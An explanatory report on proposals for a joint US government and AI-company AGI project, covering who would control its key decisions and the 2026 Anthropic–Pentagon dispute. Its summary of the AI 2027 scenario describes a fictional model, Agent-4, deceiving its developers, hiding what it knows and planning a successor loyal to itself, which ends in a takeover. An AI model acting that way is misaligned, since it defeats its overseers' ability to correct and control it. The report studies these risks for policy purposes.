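# A joint AGI project of government and frontier AI companies: who would control it

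## What a joint AGI project would be, and who has proposed one

A joint AGI project is an effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in which government officials and AI company executives jointly direct the work, whoever owns the result. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at essentially all cognitive work. The United States has not set up such a project. A commission that advises Congress has recommended something close to one, a former OpenAI employee has predicted one for the late 2020s, and in October 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for nationalizing the AI companies outright. These arrangements differ considerably, including in who would control the project.

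Private companies currently do most of the work toward AGI. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Training requires many specialized chips running for a long time, and people in the field call this combination of hardware and time "compute". Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute, including a thief or a government ministry, can run the model even without the lab's consent.

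Several of the proposals are really about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. They predict that it will follow AGI quickly, and most of the comparisons with nuclear weapons make sense only if it does.

### From regulation to nationalization

Strictly speaking, nationalization means transferring a company or its assets to state ownership. Most proposals do not go that far. The table lists the main forms of state involvement, roughly in order of how much control the state gains.

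| Form | Who owns the weights | Who employs the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | The company | The company |
| Contracts | The company, though the state may run a copy on its own secure systems | The company; some staff hold security clearances |
| Partial ownership | The company, in which the state holds shares | The company |
| Public-private partnership | Whoever the agreement names: the companies, a joint venture or the state | The companies or the joint venture, alongside officials |
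| Centralized project | The body that runs the only permitted project, public or private | That body, or labs that lend it their researchers |
| Full nationalization | The state | The state, or a company that the state owns |

Regulation can constrain companies more than its place at the top suggests. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. An order that President Trump issued in 2026 looks milder. It rejects licensing and creates a voluntary 30-day process for labs to let the government examine a model before release. Yet at about the same time, officials directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5, a model that the company had judged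 ready for the public. The officials were concerned about a way around the model's safeguards, but Anthropic maintained that this weakness was limited and did not justify the restriction. Although Anthropic owned the weights and employed everyone involved, some users still lost access to the model.

Under a contract, the state is a customer of the AI company. Anthropic had put its Claude models into classified government systems but did not allow their use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026, it clashed with the Department of War over who sets such limits, a question that owning the model weights does not settle.

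When a government owns part of an AI company, the rights attached to its stake matter more than the stake's size. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public, rather than a handful of billionaires, to decide "who will own and control" the future of AI. He proposes a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, paid in shares to a government-run fund. According to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), which is hostile to the plan, the government would get votes, board seats and the power to block decisions. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, describes small non-voting stakes whose returns would go into a public AI fund. Those stakes would give the state money but no say in what the lab trains, so of the two arrangements, only Sanders's would be a joint project in the sense used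 here.

Unlike the other rows, centralization is defined by exclusion, meaning that only one project in a country or alliance may train the most capable models. The owner of that project could be the state or a consortium of companies that the state protects from competition. A government could also nationalize a single lab without centralizing, by leaving the lab's rivals free to continue.

The cost of full nationalization depends on whether the state compensates the owners. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* puts half the equity of the top seven AI companies at around $2.5 trillion and notes that the Constitution requires the government to give just compensation for what it takes. At that valuation, all seven companies would cost about $5 trillion. Some of the money would buy businesses unrelated to AGI, such as Google's search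 and advertising. A government that wanted only a company's AI lab would have to separate it from the parent company.

### The proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the best-known version of the idea in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the US government will have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and he insists that he means this more as a forecast than a recommendation. He expects the government to act as suddenly as it did in March 2020, when Congress went within weeks from ignoring the coronavirus to appropriating more than a tenth of GDP. In his scenario, AI systems keep improving, and then a model hacks critical systems by itself, Chinese spies are discovered inside the labs, or something similar alarms the government in 2026 or 2027. The leading labs "voluntarily" merge (his quotation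 marks), a few hundred researchers move to a secure site, and Congress spends trillions of dollars on chips and power.

He expects the project to resemble the Pentagon's relations with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps as a joint venture between cloud companies, AI labs and the government. In the table's terms, that is both a public-private partnership and a centralized project. He thinks literal nationalization, with researchers on the military payroll, is possible but not necessary. In a footnote, he concedes that the arrangement he expects would be remarkably private for a technology he ranks with weapons of mass destruction, since private firms make components for nuclear weapons but the government never lets them possess a finished one.

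He also doesn't expect the project to keep that form for ever. He thinks the companies in the consortium will turn to civilian uses once the dangerous period has passed, as Boeing did when it built bombers with the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner. He says little about how the project would be governed internally. He suggests that key officials should perhaps need Senate confirmation, since Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. He also asks how the checks and balances would work, and answers that "scarcely any attention has gone into figuring this out."

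An official call followed in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to racing to AGI. This was the first of the report's 32 recommendations, and all 12 members voted to approve the report. It defines AGI as systems that match or exceed people in every cognitive domain and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These are two different standards, and the second is close to superintelligence.

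The recommendation includes two concrete measures. Congress would give the executive branch authority and money for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies, and the secretary of defense would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX Rating", which marks them as a national priority. The recommendation does not specify who would run the programme or own the weights. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the programme would have to be "contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the Commission had more or less left the matter to the executive branch. As written, then, the proposal is a large procurement programme, and the officials who would run it would also decide its form. Kuiken's reason for the programme was that the United States must be first. A journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter objected on the day the report appeared that the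 Commission was calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence".

A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review takes this as an early sign of contingency planning rather than a plan, which seems right, since the phrase gives no details.

The demand for outright seizure comes from the left. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a column for the news site Zeteo, treats AI as a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich men should not hold. He cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and kept working there. Ackerman argues that outsiders cannot see into the labs, so they cannot tell whether the people inside are building an extinction machine or inflating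 a share price. He also attacks a bill, supported by Anthropic, under which regulators would block a model's release above a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. He calls this permission to kill up to 50 people. That is a polemical reading of a trigger for intervention, but he is right that a company is helping to write the threshold for its own regulation.

Some readers took the column for a bailout plan. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, reposted with a new introduction on 2 November, Ackerman (2026) replied that the owners should get nothing. He rejects the model France used in the 1980s, when it paid industry heavily for its nationalizations. He sees the issue as one of sovereignty and the Defense Production Act as a possible legal tool. Seizure without payment would conflict with the compensation rule, so his version depends on a legal fight that the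 other proposals mostly avoid.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) make a similar but conditional proposal (this is Nathan E. Sanders, not the senator). They would have the government take over the labs if they fail commercially, when it might be able to acquire them without outbidding enthusiastic investors. Some on the left oppose nationalization. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that employers want AI in order to cheapen labor and concentrate power, and that a change of owner would not change this purpose.

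During the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said it had long seemed to him that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports. He added that this did not look very likely on the current trajectory, and he offered no plan for it. The technology journalist Casey Newton, cited in the same article, thinks Altman does not want a government takeover, at least for now. Still, Altman's remark suggests that the idea has some appeal inside the industry.

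### The reasons for a government role

Advocates often argue that model weights need protection from theft, that domestic labs should stop racing one another, and that a technology this dangerous belongs under public authority.

Aschenbrenner considers the danger of theft almost sufficient reason on its own for a joint project. He thinks a private company probably could not protect its model weights if Chinese intelligence made them its top target. A serious defense would require extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, work inside secure rooms, restrictions on leaving, and guards for the data centers. Much of this can come only from the state. Without such security, he argues, a lab's safety precautions hardly matter, because a thief will run the same model with fewer precautions.

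This is a good argument for involving the intelligence agencies but a weaker one for merging the labs or taking them over, since the government can require most of these measures by contract, as it does with firms that build secret aircraft. A takeover also wouldn't make the hardware secure. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that AI chips are fabricated and packaged largely in Taiwan and that bringing the supply chains home would take years. A national project built in the meantime from existing components could bring Chinese devices for spying or sabotage into its data centers.

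The argument about racing is that commercial incentives push labs to hurry. A lab that pauses to study a safety problem loses ground to one that does not, and each can truthfully say that its rivals would not wait. The founders of OpenAI, and later those of Anthropic, said that they feared unrestrained corporate development and could be trusted to do better, but Schneier and Sanders argue that the same market incentives then captured both companies. Aschenbrenner adds that if the United States is ahead of China, it might want to "spend" some of its lead on safety work. A merged project could decide to do this itself, whereas separate labs would have to agree among themselves.

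A joint project would not necessarily slow down. The Commission wants its programme in order to race. Aschenbrenner imagines the project's leaders looking at ambiguous safety measurements and wondering whether to delay a training run by three months, just as reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is pressing ahead. Removing domestic competitors does not make that choice easier. It helps only if the leaders want to slow down and believe that the foreign rival leaves them enough time, and an openly national project may give the rival a reason to speed up.

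The argument for public authority spans the widest political distance among the writers. Ackerman wants to break the power of the companies' owners and Aschenbrenner admires the private sector, but Ackerman's point about sovereignty is nearly the same as Aschenbrenner's about the chain of command. Aschenbrenner supposes that superintelligence will at first be the most powerful military weapon in existence. He argues that societies settled long ago that elected governments command such weapons. They keep the government's nuclear arsenal in check through courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders, not by letting companies have arsenals of their own. Those institutions have lasted for centuries, he says, while the special boards that AI labs set up to restrain themselves "collapsed the first time they were tested".

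The argument is weakest where it assumes that those institutions would restrain a government project. Courts and legislatures restrain an army partly because they have had a long time to learn how, and because an army needs the cooperation of very many people. Aschenbrenner notes in passing, as a point against private control, that a lab's chief executive might one day not need employees' cooperation because AI systems would have replaced most of them. This applies equally to an official running a government project, but he does not pursue it.

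### The case against, and the case for something looser

In a June 2026 piece for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer rejects any government stake in AI companies, from a small share of equity to full ownership. He says such proposals all assume that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets, and he thinks the history of communications technology shows otherwise. He argues that markets discover which ideas work by letting firms try them and fail. Once officials own part of the industry, they must choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and firms learn to please them. He expects the United States to lose ground to other countries as a result, because private investment and openness to newcomers put American technology ahead.

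Thierer's best example is the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to identify the public interest with the companies it regulates. President Carter later put him on the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and prices. Kahn concluded that the airlines had such a firm hold on the agency that the only remedy was to abolish it, which he then helped to do. Thierer also worries about speech. People increasingly get their information through AI models, and a government with influence inside the companies could shape what the models tell them. He quotes Greg Lukianoff of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, who fears that a state monopoly on advanced AI could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself".

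Some of this fits frontier AI badly. Thierer contrasts central planning with thousands of entrepreneurs, whereas Aschenbrenner expects the cost of computing clusters to leave two or three leading players whatever the state does. Thierer would presumably answer that the leaders change, and he notes that the public had never heard of some of today's top firms a few years ago. He offers nothing specific on stolen weights, and the remedies he prefers, broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulation, would not stop a foreign intelligence service. But Kahn's observation applies directly to a joint project. An agency that depends on a handful of labs for its most important programme has strong reasons to protect them, and it would have fewer other companies to turn to than the Civil Aeronautics Board had.

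Other critics accept that the government will take more control of AI but doubt that it will create a single project. They expect "soft nationalization," in which the government gains control of the labs through rules, contracts, security requirements or partial stakes but leaves most of the ownership unchanged. They argue that the AI industry is very different from atomic physics in 1942, because the labs already have enormous private investment, shareholders who would sue, and products used throughout the economy. American officials also tend to credit competition for the country's lead over China and would hesitate to end it. Most importantly, officials can get most of what they want through less drastic measures. They can demand reports on training runs, station inspectors inside a lab, require approval before the largest runs, screen customers, or insist on a board seat. These critics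 expect the government to adopt these measures one after another as its worries grow and to take over a company only if the measures fail, so there may be no clear point at which regulation becomes nationalization.

The Cairo Review says this is already under way and expects it to proceed in stages. First, the government monitors the labs through tests and reports. Next, it requires its consent for some training runs and releases. Then it brings selected models into classified work, with secure facilities and priority access to chips and power. The likely result is privately owned labs that operate much like the defense industry. The events of 2026 fit this account better than they fit a merger. The order on pre-release testing and the restriction on Fable 5 both extended government influence over private labs, but neither transferred shares or researchers to the state. These events are decent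 evidence about the early stages, but they don't show much about what would happen in a crisis, which has not yet come, and Aschenbrenner's window runs to 2028.

The Chinese government has far more power than the US government to seize a company, but according to the same article it prefers to steer its labs through registration rules, procurement and the allocation of compute. A takeover could drive away a lab's engineers and slow the work that makes the lab valuable. Legal obstacles are therefore probably not the only thing keeping the US government from nationalizing its labs.

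The two forecasts are closer than their names suggest. Aschenbrenner also expects contracts and private employers, but he thinks the labs will merge into one. The forecasts differ on whether Washington can feel safe with several separate labs, and on how suddenly it will become alarmed. The Cairo Review allows that a shock, such as a model crossing a recognized danger threshold or a Chinese breakthrough, could push the government beyond indirect methods. A merger at that point would at least need money from Congress, which could attach conditions. The gradual route gives Congress no such opportunity. In the Fable 5 affair, intelligence agencies, White House officials, Anthropic and its cloud provider, Amazon, seem to have improvised the decision among themselves, and nobody has since settled which of them had the authority to make it.

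## Who would make the decisions inside the project

The Fable 5 affair turned on a single decision: whether people outside Anthropic could use a particular model. An AGI project would face that decision repeatedly, along with others that different people could hold. At least seven of them affect who controls the project:

- what to train, including which skills to emphasize and how much compute to spend
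- who holds the weights
- who may instruct the models, and for what purposes
- what the models must refuse, whoever is asking
- who gets access to the most capable models
- who sees the usage logs, which record what people asked the models to do and what the models did
- who can order a halt to training or use

These decisions depend on one another. Anyone with a model's weights and enough compute can retrain it, and retraining can remove its refusals. A rule about what the model must refuse therefore lasts only as long as whoever holds the weights chooses to keep it. If the company and a government department each hold a copy, the two copies could end up with different rules.

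AI companies write down their rules for a model in a document, which OpenAI calls a model specification and Anthropic calls a constitution. The document sets out whose instructions take priority and which limits no instruction can override. Such a limit restrains the head of a project only if the head cannot rewrite the document alone. Even then, the model may not follow it. Developers train the model on the document and then watch how it behaves, because they cannot yet tell from the weights whether the training worked.

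Access to the logs is most useful to someone who can also act on them. An auditor with no power to halt anything can only complain or go to the press about what the logs show, and an official who does have that power must wait for an insider to report a problem if they never see the logs themselves.

The table shows who would probably make each decision under three of the forms of state involvement described earlier. Particular laws and contracts could assign any of these decisions to someone else.

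| Decision | Regulated private lab | Public-private partnership | Nationalized project |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to train | Company executives, within legal limits | A joint board; officials also have influence through funding | The official in charge, within the budget that Congress grants |
| Who holds the weights | The company | Whichever side the agreement names, or both | The state |
| Who may instruct the models, and for what | The company, and customers within its terms of use | The joint board, unless each side keeps its own line of command | Officials, up to the President |
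| What the models must refuse | The company, plus anything the law forbids | The joint board, perhaps only with both sides' consent | The official in charge, subject to law |
| Who gets access | The company, unless the government restricts it | The joint board, with security clearances for secret work | The state, through clearances |
| Who sees the logs | The company, and regulators where the law entitles them | Both sides, if the agreement provides for it | The state's own managers and inspectors, and Congress if it insists |
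| Who can order a halt | Company executives, and a regulator if the law allows | Either side alone or both together, as the agreement provides | The official in charge or the President |

The partnership column has the fewest firm answers because the company and the government would negotiate most of them and might keep the result secret. They could agree on a dual veto, under which both must consent before the project acts. This would work badly for halting a training run, because either side could keep a dangerous run going by refusing consent. Letting either side halt a run alone would avoid that problem, but each could then threaten to do so to win an unrelated dispute.

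Nationalization puts nearly everything under one chain of command. This makes it easier to say who is responsible, but it takes away the company's power to veto decisions. Individual researchers could still resign, and Congress could still withhold money.

In all three columns, the person with formal authority may know much less than the staff. An official who approves a training run will probably rely on the lab's researchers to explain what it involves. As AI systems take over more of the research, the researchers will in turn rely on those systems.

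Few people have tried to say who would fill these positions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes four ways countries might respond to advanced AI and lists research questions for each. In one, a US National Project, the government races to build advanced AI and gain unilateral control over its development worldwide. The question of who would lead such a project is still unanswered.

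### The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) offers one detailed answer. It is a forecast in the form of a month-by-month fictional story about OpenBrain, an invented company that leads the American race to AGI. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aimed for predictive accuracy, and they drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They do not endorse many of the choices their characters make.

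In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the government's role begins with a contract in late 2026, when the Department of Defense starts buying OpenBrain's help with cyber operations, data analysis and research. They say in a note that the contract uses Other Transaction Authority, which frees an agency from most of the usual procurement rules, and has a DX rating, the priority rating that the U.S.-China Commission wanted for the AI supply chain. They chose this form to be concrete and are not at all confident that it is the most likely one.

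By January 2027, OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2 that it keeps from the public. Apart from spies, 250 people know its full capabilities. Of these, 200 work at the company, including ten executives and ten alignment researchers, who try to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. The other 50 are officials from the White House, the defense and energy departments, and two agencies that deal with AI safety and cybersecurity. Nobody from Congress or the courts is among them. In the story, those institutions are too slow, divided, deferential to the President or poorly informed to intervene.

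Over the following months, the government becomes more involved in the company. China steals Agent-2's weights in February, and the White House responds by placing military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team. In May, the contract requires security clearances, and some employees who sympathize with AI safety lose their positions because they might become whistleblowers. By August, the government is wiretapping employees.

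None of this gives officials a vote on what OpenBrain does with its models. In October, a whistleblower leaks a memo to the *New York Times* in which alignment researchers explain why they suspect that a newer model, Agent-4, is working against them. The White House then expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee, a joint management body that includes several government employees alongside the company's leaders. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs off after intense protests by OpenBrain's employees. The committee's authority therefore comes from a contract between the government and a company that need each other.

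Its first major decision is whether to stop using Agent-4. The worried researchers argue that everything now depends on a system that may be deceiving them. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that the leading Chinese project is only two months behind. The chief executive, who pretends to be neutral, suggests more safety training and closer monitoring so work can continue at almost full speed. The story splits into two endings at this point.

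In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. The scenario gives no breakdown of the votes between executives and officials. Agent-4 keeps working after the vote, but its copies lose the shared memory they used to coordinate. OpenBrain shuts it down only after an enlarged research team, including several dozen outside experts, catches it hiding what it knows.

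The committee's reach then grows when the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five companies closest behind OpenBrain and to sell OpenBrain most of their compute. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent. The rivals' leaders go along in return for concessions, including a place in the project. In a note, Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that taking the rivals' data centers would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resisted, and they suggest that offering membership might win their cooperation.

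The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Either group could outnumber the other by as much as two to one, which could decide a majority vote. The imbalance might matter less for changes to the "Spec", OpenBrain's model specification. The Spec had vaguely implied that the chain of command ended with the company's leadership, but any change to it now requires sign-off from the full committee. This could mean that every member must agree, which would let a single executive or official block a change, or that the whole committee votes, in which case the larger group may still get its way.

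The committee also opens the logs of all model interactions to every member, their staff and their AI assistants, so that no member can secretly use a superintelligent model to plot against the others. It also decides who may use the models. Before the 2028 election, the members argue about who may ask the newest model for campaign advice, since they do not all support the same candidate. They agree to give both major parties equal access, partly on principle and partly because somebody might blow the whistle. The President consults the committee on policy towards China but chooses the strategy himself. He also oversees the whole leadership structure, although he is formally just one of its many members.

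The shared logs protect the committee's members from one another but do little to protect anyone outside it. During the campaign, the Vice President describes the committee to voters only as a group of national security experts and technocrats. When his opponent calls for Congress to control the AI systems, the Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow. By the end, the committee holds the hard power and must eventually either surrender it to democratic institutions or use it against them. *AI 2027* treats both outcomes as plausible.

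In the race ending, the committee lets OpenBrain continue, and people lose control of the AI systems. By the time of the vote, Agent-4 has significant control over the company's daily operations and handles its cybersecurity. It plans to build a successor loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the Spec. A committee in this position could keep every formal power on the list and still decide nothing important, because the AI systems would no longer carry out its decisions.

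The vote counts have no value as evidence, because the plot requires the committee to decide differently in each ending. The committee's origin is more instructive. Congress never votes on the committee, which grows out of a procurement contract through a series of alarms, much as The Cairo Review expects real government control to grow. The slowdown ending depends on researchers finding a training method that makes the models follow the Spec, an assumption Kokotajlo and colleagues themselves call optimistic. Without such a method, the right to approve the Spec would give much less control over the models.

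### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The United States has a voluntary agreement and a federal task force, both from the autumn of 2026, but no body on which officials and AI executives vote together about the labs' models. The agreement and the task force both have "super intelligence" in their names, which here means AI in general. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use the phrase in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law permits.

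On the same day, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Elon Musk signed for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Dario Amodei for Anthropic, according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for the chip designer Nvidia. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

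1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also prevent models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
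4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the arrangement, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

In the one-page accord, the companies also agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Trump called its standards "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Ignoring the accord would therefore not in itself be illegal, though regulators might treat a false public claim of compliance as deception under consumer law. The signatories say that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".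 That would be a matter for Congress, where members have drafted their own AI bills.

The accord left the dates open. Officials and representatives of the six companies met on 3 December to set some of them, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The White House said only that each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review its compliance.

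A company may hire its auditor a month before it has settled the minimum standards for the controls that the auditor will judge, which is slightly awkward. The company also chooses the auditor and presumably pays it. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors apply accounting rules that their clients did not write, whereas here the companies will write the standards themselves, at least at first.

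The officials at the December meeting belonged to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Trump named three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human-resources agency. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members, although Trump's announcement did not mention them.

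According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its job is to coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI, and to deal on the government's behalf with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. Trump's announcement gave Congress no role in the Force. Like the committee in *AI 2027*, the Force answers to the President, but it is entirely inside the government and no company has a seat on it.

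Within 120 days, the Force must report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government's role should be. Counted from the announcement, the deadline is about 1 February 2027, a day after the target for the first board committee meetings, so the report can draw on very little experience of how the accord works. Townhall (2026), a conservative site that favors the administration's approach, says the Force will also review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, jailbreaks and other failures, then recommend better responses, including some under existing government powers.

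At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force adopted a charter and asked the President's science advisers to study three areas of risk, according to *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) in RedState, another conservative outlet. The areas are cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Clayton said the members had also set out a protocol for ensuring the companies carry out the accord. That gives the Force a supervisory role of sorts, but its members' real powers come from their other jobs. Ferguson's commission, for instance, is already investigating AI companies over incidents in which their systems allegedly went rogue.

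### What the executives still decide

The accord and the Force both leave companies to choose what to train. The first layer requires a company to monitor a model during training, but a company that complies fully can still train whatever it likes, at whatever scale it can afford. The Force's only step on this question so far is the science advisers' study of model control, which might lead to a recommendation.

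The weights also stay where they were. None of the four layers covers who may hold a copy or how well a company must guard it against theft, although the risk of theft is Aschenbrenner's main argument for a joint project. The accord doesn't specify who may instruct the models or for what purposes. Anthropic and the Department of War fought over this in early 2026, and a similar dispute could break out again without either side violating the accord.

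The accord comes closest to making a rule on the question of what models refuse to do. A company that promises to keep its models from hacking other people's systems has accepted a limit on their behavior, and in practice the areas named in the first layer will probably shape what models refuse. But the company's executives still write the specification and can change it without asking the Force, and the accord doesn't promise that a model will refuse an improper order from them. In *AI 2027*, changes to the Spec were at least a joint decision by the committee.

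Under the accord, the companies still control access to their models, although the Fable 5 restriction showed that the government can interfere by other routes. The government's role in approving releases is a separate subject. The accord doesn't say which employees may use a model before release, or for what. This is a large gap, because a lab may use its best model internally for months before the public sees it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain exploits a similar gap. It agrees to share models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment but defines deployment as release to outsiders, so the institute never sees the most important models.

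The accord could let a few more people see the logs. An external auditor can hardly judge whether monitoring works without examining some records of what the models did. How much the auditor sees will depend on the contract with the company. The findings go to the board committee, and none of the four layers provides for sharing them with the government or the public. The Force's review of incident reporting could eventually give agencies a way to learn about failures, but a company's report after an incident would provide much less information than the standing access to all logs that the members of OpenBrain's committee give one another.

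The least clear question is who could order a halt. The board committee must see that the company fixes any problems, and determined directors could read this as authority to stop a training run. But they would depend for much of their information on the executives whose plans they were stopping. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors. Aschenbrenner complained that the labs' earlier special boards collapsed at the first test, and the accord gives the new committees no protection that would obviously make them stronger. The Force can recommend a halt to the President, who would need legal authority from another source to order one. Unless he finds it, each company's own executives and directors decide whether to stop.

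## What the government can use to press a lab

To stop a training run or make a company drop one of its rules, a President needs either a law that allows it or something the company wants that he can withhold, and he has some of both. In 2026 the Trump administration used or threatened to use several of these powers against Anthropic, so much of what outsiders know about how they work on a frontier lab comes from that case.

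### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the military could get industrial goods ahead of civilian buyers. Two powers in its first title could apply to AI companies. The President can require a company to accept a government order and fill it before its other orders. DX, the highest priority rating, puts an order ahead of all others. The President can also allocate materials, services and facilities to promote the national defense. Anyone who willfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a lab, and a year in prison, which would be a more serious threat to its chief executive.

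Both powers could apply to compute. If a lab ran short of chips, a rated order would put the government's work ahead of paying customers'. An allocation order could reserve a cloud company's data centers for a federal project while the labs that rent them waited. Officials have little practice with allocation, though. They hardly used it between the end of the Cold War and 2020, when they invoked it to keep scarce masks and gloves in the country. Before controlling the civilian market for a material, the President must also find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that the military could not otherwise get enough without seriously disrupting ordinary buyers.

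It is less clear whether the act lets the government change what a company sells. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth raised this question on 24 February 2026, when he warned Anthropic that he might declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply its Claude models without usage restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records the threat. A broad reading of the act would rely on the allocation power, which allows the President to set whatever conditions he considers necessary. On a narrow reading, the government can require a company to fill its orders first but cannot change the product.

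The Commerce Department's rules give the narrow reading some support. A supplier may reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its restrictions were terms of sale, and that a Claude retrained to refuse less was a product it had never sold. No court had to decide whether those arguments were right. Lawfare noted that by 27 February the administration had apparently dropped this threat for a more dramatic one.

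The act is a poor basis for the seizure Ackerman wants. The 1950 version allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A President who used the allocation power to take over a lab would be claiming a power that Congress once granted and then let expire. The forced sale of rivals' compute in *AI 2027* has the same weakness. Congress also has to renew the act periodically, and can narrow or widen these powers each time.

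### Procurement

The simplest way to press a supplier is to stop buying from it. Agencies can largely choose their vendors and terms, and a company that refuses the terms loses the sale. In July 2025, Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million from what is now the Department of War, which was already using a special version of Claude for national security work.

The usage policy for that version permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new department platform, GenAI.mil. Officials asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". According to Judge Rita Lin's order in the California case, the company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

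Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave technical reasons as well as moral ones. He argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

Hegseth told Anthropic at the February meeting that its concerns were "understandable", but he objected to the company having any say and added that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Michael later stated that Anthropic's leaders had said, in a meeting on 4 December 2025, that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander could reasonably find that alarming. However, Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought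 any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the government's case in moderate terms for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful uses while the military depends on it. This is a good argument for choosing a different vendor. The department had already applied the same reasoning to all AI vendors on 9 January, when Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

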